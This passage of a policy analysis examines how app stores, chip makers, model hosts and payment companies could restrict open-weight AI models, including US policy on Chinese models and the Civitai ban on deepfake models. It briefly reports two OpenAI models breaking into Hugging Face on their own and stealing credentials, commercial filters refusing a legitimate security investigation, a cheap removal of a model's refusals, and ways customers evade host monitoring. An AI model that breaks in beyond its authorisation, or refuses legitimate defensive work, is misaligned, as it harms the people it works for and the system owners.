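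The age signal goes to apps, and a GGUF file, which holds model weights, is not an app. AB 1856, the amending bill, defines an application as software that a user can run and excludes components not offered to consumers as stand-alone programs. A model hub would therefore probably not have to request an age signal before someone downloads weights, though a file that combines the weights with a runtime might count as an application.

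The original Act caused most difficulty for volunteer-run systems such as Debian and FreeBSD. It defines an operating system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the software, which could include a few volunteers with no legal department. Many of these projects don't register their users and don't know who has installed the system. Anyone can also remove the age question from the code and share the modified version. One protest project has promised to publish tools that do this.

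In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation* (2026), four organisations, including the FreeBSD Foundation, warned that age-attestation laws could become so complex that only large commercial vendors could comply, and that smaller projects might shut down. The concern seems reasonable, since penalties for each affected child could quickly exceed a volunteer project's budget.

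California's legislature responded by passing AB 1856 on 27 August 2026. LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026) shows that the bill exempts anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets people copy, share and change it. Unless the governor vetoed the bill, most Linux distributions should be exempt. The bill also limits the duty to systems with an account setup feature.

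The exemption leaves some questions open for local AI. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that it is unclear what happens when a company builds an open-source system into a commercial product. It also points out that the wording about applications is in the definition of an operating system provider. The developer of an open-source model runner may therefore still have to request the age signal, even on a system that is exempt from supplying one. A teenager could avoid the signal by using an exempt system, but few will replace their computer's operating system for this.

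### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Chip makers work one level below the operating system. Their best-known attempt to control how people use consumer hardware involved cryptocurrency, and it failed within about 15 months.

In early 2021, miners were buying graphics cards to earn Ethereum, and gamers couldn't find any in shops. Nvidia wanted to keep its new GeForce RTX 3060 cards for gamers and sell miners a separate product line, so it released the 3060 that February with a limiter meant to detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The driver, the chip and the card's built-in software checked each other, which Nvidia said would stop people removing the limit.

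In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on Ethereum mining for some cards, and copies were already circulating when it withdrew the driver. Nvidia put the limiter on other new cards from May. By August, the makers of one mining program had recovered about 70% of normal mining speed on them, and in May 2022 another company restored full speed. Ethereum stopped relying on mining that September, so the limit no longer served a purpose.

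Nvidia could detect Ethereum mining because all miners had to perform the same calculation, which used memory in a distinctive pattern. Language models would be harder to single out because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers, as do image generators and the AI features in games and photo editors. A driver could perhaps be made to recognise a particular model design from the size and order of these calculations, but that would not distinguish the original model from a version with its safeguards removed, since both normally have the same design.

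Slowing a model also hurts its user much less than slowing mining hurts a miner. A miner's income depends on speed, so halving a card's speed can make it unprofitable. By the earlier calculation, Qwen4-35B-A3B could generate at most about 67 tokens a second on one ordinary machine. At half that speed, it would still write faster than most people read. A limiter would have to make the model almost unusable to change many people's behaviour, and users could then switch to another company's chip or run the model on the computer's main processor, which llama.cpp also supports.

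Old hardware is also harder to restrict. Nvidia built the limiter into new cards, so the millions already sold kept their full speed. A driver update could bring a limit on AI models to existing cards. People could avoid it by keeping the old driver, but they would miss bug fixes and support for new games.

The amount of memory chip makers put on a card is a cruder limit, but harder to avoid. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough at 4 bits per weight for a model of somewhat under 64 billion parameters. Data-centre cards have far more memory but cost many times as much, so most home computers can't run the largest models, whether or not those models have safeguards. Nvidia has commercial reasons for the difference between its cards, and competitors weaken the limit by selling desktops with much more memory.

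Nvidia also restricts use by contract. Its licence for the GeForce driver has prohibited most use in data centres since 2017. A similar term could ban running certain models, but Nvidia would have no practical way of finding a home user who broke it.

### What vendors could do and why they hold back

Apple has the most technical power because iPhones run only software it has approved in some way. It could stop every known model runner from opening on them. But in the EU, the Digital Markets Act lets Apple restrict outside apps only where strictly necessary to protect the device and its operating system, and a model that gives dangerous answers doesn't damage the phone. Apple also supplies its own model, so blocking competing models would invite a competition complaint. On Macs, Apple has less power and even less reason to use it, since it sells expensive machines with large memories to people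 who want to run open models.

Google's power over Android apps will grow as verification spreads, but Google also publishes the open-weight Gemma models and wants people to run them on phones. Microsoft could make unknown runtimes much harder to open on Windows, but it would risk breaking ordinary software that businesses depend on. Microsoft also wants developers to build with local models, as Foundry Local shows. The EU law covers Android and Windows as well as iPhones.

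Linux distributions can drop a model runtime from their own software repositories but can do little else. Nvidia makes money when people run models on its chips, so a limiter would make those chips less valuable and help AMD, Apple and Intel. When Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, it at least had angry customers who wanted the limit.

These companies are therefore unlikely to block general-purpose models voluntarily. They might act against a program built for crime, or a short list of files that are illegal to possess, because the law would protect the companies and few legitimate customers would object. A government that wants broader blocking would have to order it, and cover several vendors at once to stop users from switching systems.

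Schools and employers can restrict models much more tightly on devices they manage. Windows, macOS, iOS and Android all let an administrator decide which apps people may install or run, and users without administrator rights can't easily change the settings. A school that allows only approved programs can keep Ollama off its laptops without having to recognise model files. The school would also need to check the approved programs, since a web browser or a programming tool such as Python can also run a model. These controls wouldn't affect pupils' own phones and home computers.

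## Acting through companies that host open models

Pupils at a school that keeps Ollama off its laptops may still use an open model through a website, where another company hosts the model for them. The host sees every prompt they send, but it controls only its own copy of the model.

### Who hosts open models

| Kind of host | Examples | Whom it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Mostly businesses with billing accounts, many with contracts |
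| Specialist provider | Together AI, Fireworks | Software developers and companies of all sizes |
| Router | OpenRouter | Customers on one side, other providers on the other |
| Hub with its own service | Hugging Face | People who already have an account on the hub |
| The model's developer | Moonshot, DeepSeek | Anyone it chooses to accept |

A router passes each request to one of several providers, often whichever is cheapest or fastest. Hugging Face's service works similarly, sending most requests to partner companies. The provider running the model may then know only that the request came from the router.

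Hosted open models can reach people who have never heard of them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen through American providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One version is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. If those providers dropped Qwen, the change would affect these guests and hosts, but only Airbnb, as the providers' customer, would complain to them.

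### Why large models keep people dependent on hosts

DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 850 GB at 4 bits per weight, so almost nobody can run it at home. A user could rent machines instead, but this is expensive for light use. Suppose an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory, rents for $3 an hour. The model needs at least seven of these chips, and they usually come in machines of eight, so the user would pay $24 an hour.

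DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. At DeepSeek's price, $24 buys about 28 million tokens, so renting a machine for $24 an hour is cheaper only if it generates more than about 7,600 tokens a second for the whole hour. Counting the charge for input tokens would lower that figure somewhat. A host with many customers can keep a machine that busy, but a hobbyist can't. Tom's Hardware also concludes that running a model yourself generally saves money only with heavy, sustained use.

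Dependence could also grow if developers stop publishing weights. In July, Chinese officials were considering export limits on new open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). They published draft controls in October. If a developer had to keep the weights of its best model in China, foreigners could use that model only as a hosted service.

### What a host can do

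A host can identify its customers, filter what they send, keep records, close their accounts and withdraw a model from all of them at once. No intermediary that only supplies files or software can do all of this.

A company that hosts an open model could abruptly switch it off for all its customers, as Anthropic did with two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

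The order also shows that a rule is hard to enforce when it depends on something the host doesn't know. Most hosts have a customer's payment method and email address, which are enough to close an account but don't prove the customer's nationality or purpose. A regulator who wants to restrict only some customers must first check that hosts can identify them.

A host's filter works even after a model's own safeguards have been removed, because the filter is separate from the model's weights. According to Bot Mutiny, the congressional report on Chinese models describes a test that cut refusals by Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A host's filter will also block some legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in.

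Records help a host notice patterns that a single prompt would not reveal. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). These can be signs of large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), which takes a great many requests. The same checks could catch someone running an automated attack through a hosted open model, but they are unlikely to catch someone who asks only a few dangerous questions.

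Hosts use these powers to different degrees. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud in January 2025, it turned on a content filter by default and let customers opt out. Amazon recommended its own filter for the same model but left customers to set it up. OpenRouter accepted cryptocurrency in 2025 and stored prompts only if a customer agreed to logging. Companies change these terms often, so the current ones may differ.

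Many customers want a host to keep as little data as possible. A hospital or law firm may choose a provider because it deletes prompts immediately, but the provider then has less evidence if somebody misuses the model. Requiring every host to keep full records would help investigators, but it would also create a large store of private conversations that attackers could steal.

A determined customer can also keep any one host from seeing all of its activity. The NSA, CISA and the FBI found that Chinese AI companies spread their requests across several providers, used routers that automatically hide details about the user, and bought access through grey-market resellers. These companies wanted answers from closed American models, but the same methods would work with hosted open ones. The agencies recommend that developers, clouds and routers share information about suspicious activity, since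 each sees only part of it.

### The plans that Washington dropped in 2025

American officials have considered acting on companies that host Chinese open models and on the businesses that use them. They worry mainly that the models may contain hidden flaws and that American companies will come to depend on them, rather than that customers will misuse them, so closing abusive accounts does not address their main concerns.

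The Trump administration considered four measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*:

| Measure | What it would have done | How it would have affected a host |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Required licences for dealings with several Chinese AI companies | Legal risk in working with the developer |
| Security advisory | Warned about threats from Chinese AI companies | Fewer customers asking for the models |
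| Executive order | Allowed hosting only with a security guarantee and liability for breaches | A strong reason to drop the models |
| Supply-chain rules | Used Commerce's powers over foreign technology | Possibly a direct ban |

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four.

Axios' sources thought that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off Americans' access to a company's models unless they had a licence. That seems doubtful for weights that are already public, because the list restricts what Americans can send to a company, not what they download from it. Just Security calls it a "puzzling idea" to use export controls on what Americans import.

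Z.ai's experience is better evidence because the company, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) joint report with the House's select committee on China. Yet the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in production, along with Kimi, and its chief executive says this helped cut AI spending nearly in half. A listing may still deter a cautious bank, and it could matter more where a host needs something from the developer. The committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A host that has to sign a contract and pay fees is much easier to stop than one using a model under the MIT licence.

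The supply-chain rules could have gone further. In June 2024, the Commerce Department used such powers to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, so cutting them off soon made existing copies much less useful. A language model works without updates, so a similar rule would have to forbid companies from hosting it, not just from dealing with its developer.

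The draft executive order most directly targeted hosts. No company can honestly guarantee that a model with hundreds of billions of weights is secure, since even a deliberate change to the model can pass every check the company knows how to run. Most large cloud providers would probably have stopped offering Chinese models rather than accept the liability, so the order could have had the effect of a hosting ban even though it did not explicitly impose one.

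It might also have made some risks worse. A business that lost its American host could run the weights itself, with no outside company filtering or recording its use. Another might switch to the developer's own service and send its prompts to China, one of the outcomes officials most want to avoid.

### Kimi K3 and the return of the ban

By June 2026, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

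Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days Axios reported that officials were again considering restrictions. The model was nearly as good as the best American ones and much cheaper. Some opponents of a ban, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the government, and officials focused on national security had more influence. David Sacks, an outside adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, those labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversation about Chinese models.

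The administration then changed its argument, defending open models in general but accusing Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with answers taken covertly from Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. The new argument let officials threaten Chinese companies without opposing the open release of American models.

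Moonshot denied the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that Fable 5 had come out too late to have helped much, and Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. But in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train the model. Lambert, Ball and the agencies could all be right, because a company can copy many answers without gaining most of its model's ability from them. The dispute is about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, and has little bearing on whether an American host can run it safely.

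Officials also discussed declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, according to Just Security. The law they would use exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in blocking restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A host could argue that the exemption also covers published weights, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

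### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

In a letter, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models and asked for continued access to models "already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. According to a Lawfare article, the supporters include Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, along with more than 230 other companies and organisations.

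Several of these companies would lose money from a ban. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell hosted access to open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. OpenAI's support is more surprising, because cheap open models compete with its main product.

Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants the government to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. It also wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. According to Just Security, the distillation policy would leave American and European open models alone while removing Anthropic's main open competitors based on unproven allegations. Anthropic and the companies that signed all have a commercial interest here.

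The same article proposes testing every capable model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and admitting it to the American market only if it passes. Hosts would be the obvious place to enforce this, since a regulator can tell a few dozen companies to serve only approved models. The tests could find dangerous abilities but would be less likely to find a carefully hidden flaw, and people could still download a model that failed. China already makes entry to its market conditional on a security assessment, though its assessment focuses on political content.

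Uren opposes an outright ban because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful to network defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

### From bans to disclosure

The administration's AI framework, completed around the start of August, did not settle the dispute. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, and the framework states that it does not restrict open models once they are released. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Because it is voluntary, the framework gives Chinese developers little reason to take part and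 imposes no duty on American companies that host open models.

Officials and members of Congress then turned to milder measures. In early September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The security agencies' distillation advisory, published the same month, names six Chinese companies, but its three main recommendations are for American developers whose models those companies were copying. Unlike the advisory that officials had considered in 2025, it does not tell businesses to stop using Chinese models.

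By mid-October the US government had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A month later Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The story, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes this as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and officials had still taken no punitive action against a Chinese AI company over its models.

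On the same day, 20 November, the two House committees published their report. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems, work under federal contracts and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (reported in Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product.

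Disclosure could influence a company that worries about its reputation. Airbnb responded to Reuters by stressing that it relies "overwhelmingly" on American models and runs the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. But a company can disclose only what it knows. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Chinese Kimi model, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. A business that bought Cursor before then could have stated in good faith that it used no Chinese AI. A bill of materials would help if suppliers filled it in honestly.

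Procurement rules are stronger because a company that breaks them can lose a contract. But the government would first have to follow its own rule, and Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

Companies can usually stop using a Chinese model easily, but not always. DoorDash told the committees that it had made serious use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing. It could replace most of them almost at once, but replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months. Ordering hosts to drop these models immediately would therefore cause far more disruption than giving a year's notice.

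There is little sign so far that threats and warnings have reduced use. Chinese models took the top three places on OpenRouter by tokens in October, after three months of public accusations. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price and less worried about regulators than a typical large company, so banks or government contractors could have cut their use without it showing in OpenRouter's figures.

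### How users get round a host

The simplest way around a host's restriction is to switch to another host. If one host drops a popular model, its customers can often move within a day because many hosts accept requests in the same format. A routing service may redirect their requests without them noticing. One company's voluntary decision to drop a model therefore has very little effect on who can use it, although the decision may protect that company's reputation.

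If a law covers every host in a country, people there can still use foreign hosts, including the model's developer. Tom's Hardware expects individuals to reach foreign services easily, but expects limits on payments and apps to deter some of them. Large businesses face a harder choice, because sending customer data to an unfamiliar company abroad may break their contracts or privacy law, and their auditors are likely to notice.

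Some firms sell hosted access to safeguard-removed models, so a user who wants one may not need to download anything.

Users can also rent chips and run the model with their own software. The company that owns the chips knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but normally not which model they have loaded. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Even a thorough identity check would not reveal the model, so to enforce a ban, chip owners would have to inspect their customers' files, which most businesses would refuse to allow.

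The US has recently tightened control over rented chips for a different purpose. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce bureau that issued the rule says the aim is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026).

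The rule depends on who the customers are, not on which model they run, so American and French start-ups can still rent chips for Kimi K3. The rule could limit the foreign bypass indirectly, because a Chinese company that serves overseas customers from rented American chips may lose capacity. It also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so new hosts in those countries may find chips harder to buy.

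Finally, a user can settle for running a smaller model at home. This may be good enough for summarising documents, but it could be far less useful than the larger model for finding flaws in software. In that case, restricting hosts would have reduced the risk even though the person still uses AI.

### Which models and customers a host can affect

Hosts have the most leverage over very large models and over companies that answer to regulators. The earlier formula roughly shows the difference. Suppose every American host drops a new model at once, before anyone has a copy they can run, so that h = 0 and d = 1. The other values are invented.

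| Model and user | Share who would use a US host (c) | Share who find another way (s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model, regulated companies | 0.9 | 0.2 | 72% |
| Very large model, individuals | 0.9 | 0.7 | 27% |
| Laptop-sized model, regulated companies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Laptop-sized model, individuals | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3% |

These figures assume that the rule covers all American hosts. If only one host acts, and 95% of the regulated companies it serves move to a competitor, use of the very large model falls by 1%, assuming that host serves a fifth of all regulated companies. To reduce use substantially, a government has to cover the whole market. It can come close to the effect of an outright ban, without imposing one, by making every host liable.

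Regulated companies are easier to influence because they have staff responsible for legal risk. A bank's compliance officer may reject a model after reading a government warning, long before any law requires it, while a hobbyist won't read the warning. Small software firms are in between, and they may reconsider a model when a large customer asks what is in their product.

Criminals respond least of all. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A host with good monitoring might catch such a group or at least keep evidence for the police, but the group could avoid that host by running a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 on two of the rented chips in the earlier example for $6 an hour.

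## Checking whether a restriction worked and what it cost

When a host removes a model, its own records can't show whether customers gave up on it or moved to a competitor. Finding out requires evidence from other sites, with collection starting before the restriction becomes public.

### A procedure for measuring displacement

1. Before the announcement, list every page that offers the model or its derivatives, with each file's hash and download count. Record the counts daily for several weeks, because a page's counter may vanish with the page.
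2. Choose some similar models that nobody plans to restrict. Their downloads give an idea of what would have happened anyway.
3. After the restriction, search for copies at fixed intervals, such as a day, a week, a month and then every three months. Use the same sites and the same effort each time. Search once as a casual user would, by typing in the model's name, and once with the saved hashes.
4. Track downloads of the copies and of the likeliest substitutes.
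5. Count the legitimate uses lost, including projects that depended on the model, successful appeals, refused requests and hours of delay.

The main result is a ratio:

displacement = extra downloads elsewhere ÷ downloads lost at the restricted site

Both figures are differences from what would have happened without the restriction. Suppose a hub removes a model that had 1,000 downloads a week, and weekly downloads of copies and substitutes elsewhere rise from 400 to 900. A before-and-after comparison puts displacement at 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50%. But if downloads of the comparison models grew by 25% over the same period, the removed model would have reached 1,250 weekly downloads without the restriction, and the copies and substitutes would have reached 500. Displacement is then (900 − 500) ÷ 1,250, or 32%.

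People who save a model in the last week before a ban don't need to download it afterwards, so in download counts they look like people who stopped using it. The jump in downloads just before the ban roughly measures how many people did this.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, show how to build a better comparison. They studied two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. They followed three other forums for 48 weeks. To estimate how much deepfake activity each forum would have had if neither event had happened, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections whose activity had risen and fallen with that of its deepfake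 section before the events.

Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums. On one, the rise began before either event, so users may have anticipated the law, or something else may have caused part of the growth. The study counts posts and requests on forums. Nobody seems to have applied the same method to downloads of a banned model.

### What download counts miss

Hugging Face can count any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has recorded the public totals daily since July 2025, revealing changes that a single total would hide. It also lists several reasons why downloads differ from use. The table shows whether these and similar problems make the count too high or too low.

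| What happens | Effect on the hub's count |
|---|---|
| A company downloads a model once and serves thousands of customers | Far too low |
| A cloud provider keeps its own stored copy | Too low |
| Someone gets the file from another hub, a mirror or a friend | Adds nothing |
| Someone uses a hosted copy | Adds nothing |
| An automated software test fetches the model again and again | Too high |
| Someone downloads the model and never opens it | Too high |

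Automated downloads can make an obsolete model look popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of the runtime vLLM, whose automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce this problem, the paper's main analysis counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. That makes sense for studying trends, but someone who used the same filter to check a restriction on a two-year-old model would exclude people's downloads along with the automated ones.

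Lambert and Brand find that the other available measures of use broadly agree with Hugging Face's download counts, but their evidence comes from mainstream language models in ordinary conditions. A ban pushes people towards private sharing and other sites, which makes Hugging Face's counts less reliable when a regulator most needs them.

### Civitai before the ban

Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people is the best-documented test of a hub restriction, although nobody carried out the whole procedure. By November 2024, the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*).

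*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best measure of the earlier scale. It found almost 35,000 downloadable models for generating images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model. Of the 2,000 the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a larger image model a particular face or style. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

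The Oxford team found Civitai's models mainly through the site's "Celebrity" tag, which uploaders could leave off. The team studied labels and descriptions without generating images, so the study measures how many models were available rather than how many fakes people made.

### The ban and the archive

In the spring of 2025, Civitai tightened its rules several times under pressure from payment processors. It stopped taking cards on 23 May. From then on, users could not buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai announced it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company blamed payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe.

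Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, University of Zurich, 2025), which draws on metadata for 231,252 Civitai models. This count of deleted models is higher than the Oxford total, probably because many uploaders had not used the tag.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and users had already begun to organise on the chat service Discord. They saved models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model", so that they would not appear in a search there for a celebrity's name. People found the copies through a separate index that matched a model's old name, address or hash to its new location. By July, 404 Media had used the Zurich data to trace over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

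That is about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. The true share was probably higher, because volunteers were still adding copies and some people would have kept theirs private. The reporter could trace the copies only because Wagner and Cetinic had recorded names, addresses and hashes before the ban, as in the first step of the procedure above. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find identical files without judging what any of them produced.

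Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and it does not appear to have announced a general removal. Its ban on non-consensual sexual content did not explicitly cover models of real people. Some of the copies had other plausible uses. For example, two depicted Vladimir Putin and could have been used for satire.

A year later, the archive still relied heavily on Hugging Face. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models on eight sites, all advertised for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. Among the models listed on the archive, it found links to 3,820 files in 942 Hugging Face repositories, uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had a missing or empty description, so other users had little reason to report them. At half an hour each, one person could review all 942 repositories in about 12 working weeks.

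The same archive listed 997 models that were still available after Civitai had removed them. Most models in the study were for sexual images of fictional or generic characters, or copied protected characters, and only 935 showed real people. Comparing that figure with Oxford's 35,000 doesn't show that the ban removed 97% of deepfake models, because Wang and colleagues searched for explicit keywords, which would miss models with generic names.

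### What happened on rival sites

Tensor.Art and SeaArt, two sites similar to Civitai, hosted copies of its models. Wang and colleagues found 781 models of the kinds they studied on Tensor.Art, 297 of them labelled as coming from Civitai, and 806 on SeaArt, 749 of them with that label. Both sites' written policies restrict deepfakes of real people, so users who moved there were still subject to rules.

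The study does not report when each copy arrived, how traffic changed after the ban, or how many of the real-person models on either site came from Civitai. These figures therefore show that rivals copy Civitai's models, but not how many Civitai users moved.

Average downloads suggest a copy often reaches far fewer people than the original. The models in the study averaged 1,549 downloads each on Civitai, 172 on SeaArt and fewer than 3 on Tensor.Art. The comparison is rough because the sites hold different models and people may generate images on a site without downloading a model.

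Some of the movement began before the ban. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April, and the archive added a large batch of Civitai models the next day. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration, but a single automated import could have produced the same spike, and uploads of new models to Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. Users seem to have been backing up models while continuing to use Civitai.

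### Whether people used the models less

No study appears to have counted how many people used models of real people before and after the ban. Two studies of the forum 4chan come closest.

Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin after the ban, so they cannot compare this rise with the level before it. One user complained that they could not find models of two celebrities and said people now had to make new ones privately. This is anecdotal, but it is what we would expect if the ban had made models harder to find.

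Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests on the forum for someone else to make images, and found replies with a result for only 62 of them. Their software probably missed some replies, but a person without the skill to run a model still could not rely on the forum to replace Civitai.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied another part of 4chan for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes. Among the sexual AI models that users shared through one archive, 63% had at some point disappeared from the site that first hosted them. This figure doesn't show what share of deleted models survived, because Cui and colleagues collected only links that still worked and would have missed any model that could no longer be found.

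About 56% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities. Newer image and video tools can work from a single photo, so users don't need a separate model of each person. A ban on models of named people doesn't cover these tools, so someone who measured only downloads of the banned models could report success even if users had switched to the newer tools.

There is good evidence that copies survived and that determined users could still get them a year later. It does not show that casual use was unchanged, and casual use probably fell. Before the ban, a visitor could search one of the most popular AI image sites by name. Afterwards, the visitor had to know about an archive or a forum, and many models were no longer easy to find.

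### Payment companies as an intermediary

Payment processors influence which models are available by threatening the income of the site that hosts them, though they never handle the model files themselves. In Civitai's case, this pressure had more visible effect than years of complaints and press coverage, but because of the new laws, the effect can't be attributed to the payment companies alone.

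The threat of losing card payments works on a site that depends on them, but not on volunteers who share files for free, as those behind the archive did. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which restricting payments did little to deter websites, because the sites found other sources of money. Civitai also turned to cryptocurrency.

Payment companies might do more about people who sell models or made-to-order images. Wang and colleagues found a group of 668 models whose makers advertised custom work and displayed 914 completed commissions. Of the outside links they collected from model pages, 43% led to sites where people sell images, models or subscriptions. Cutting off payments to those sellers would affect far fewer uninvolved people than cutting off payments to a whole hub.

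A payment company also has little reason to distinguish carefully between abuse and lawful adult material, because it loses little by dropping one risky site and the site's users are not its customers. The card cut-off stopped everyone from buying Buzz, including people who made landscapes or game characters. Payment pressure can make a commercial hub change its rules quickly, but it is a poor way to decide what those rules should be. A regulator that relies on it should at least publish the standard it wants payment companies to apply and give sites a way to appeal.

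### What restrictions cost Hugging Face's investigators

A restriction that stops few criminals can still hinder everyone else, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its July 2026 break-in. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models, acting on their own, broke in and stole several credentials.

The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted AI models to reconstruct what had happened, identify the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, the team had to send the models real attack commands and malicious code, which the commercial providers' filters blocked. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

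The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company's systems. Hugging Face does not report how long the refusals delayed it. A company without the staff or hardware to switch models would presumably have lost more time.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a team responding to an attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious files or get its account flagged (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in this argument because his company depends on open models. In its own report, Hugging Face is more careful, writing that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

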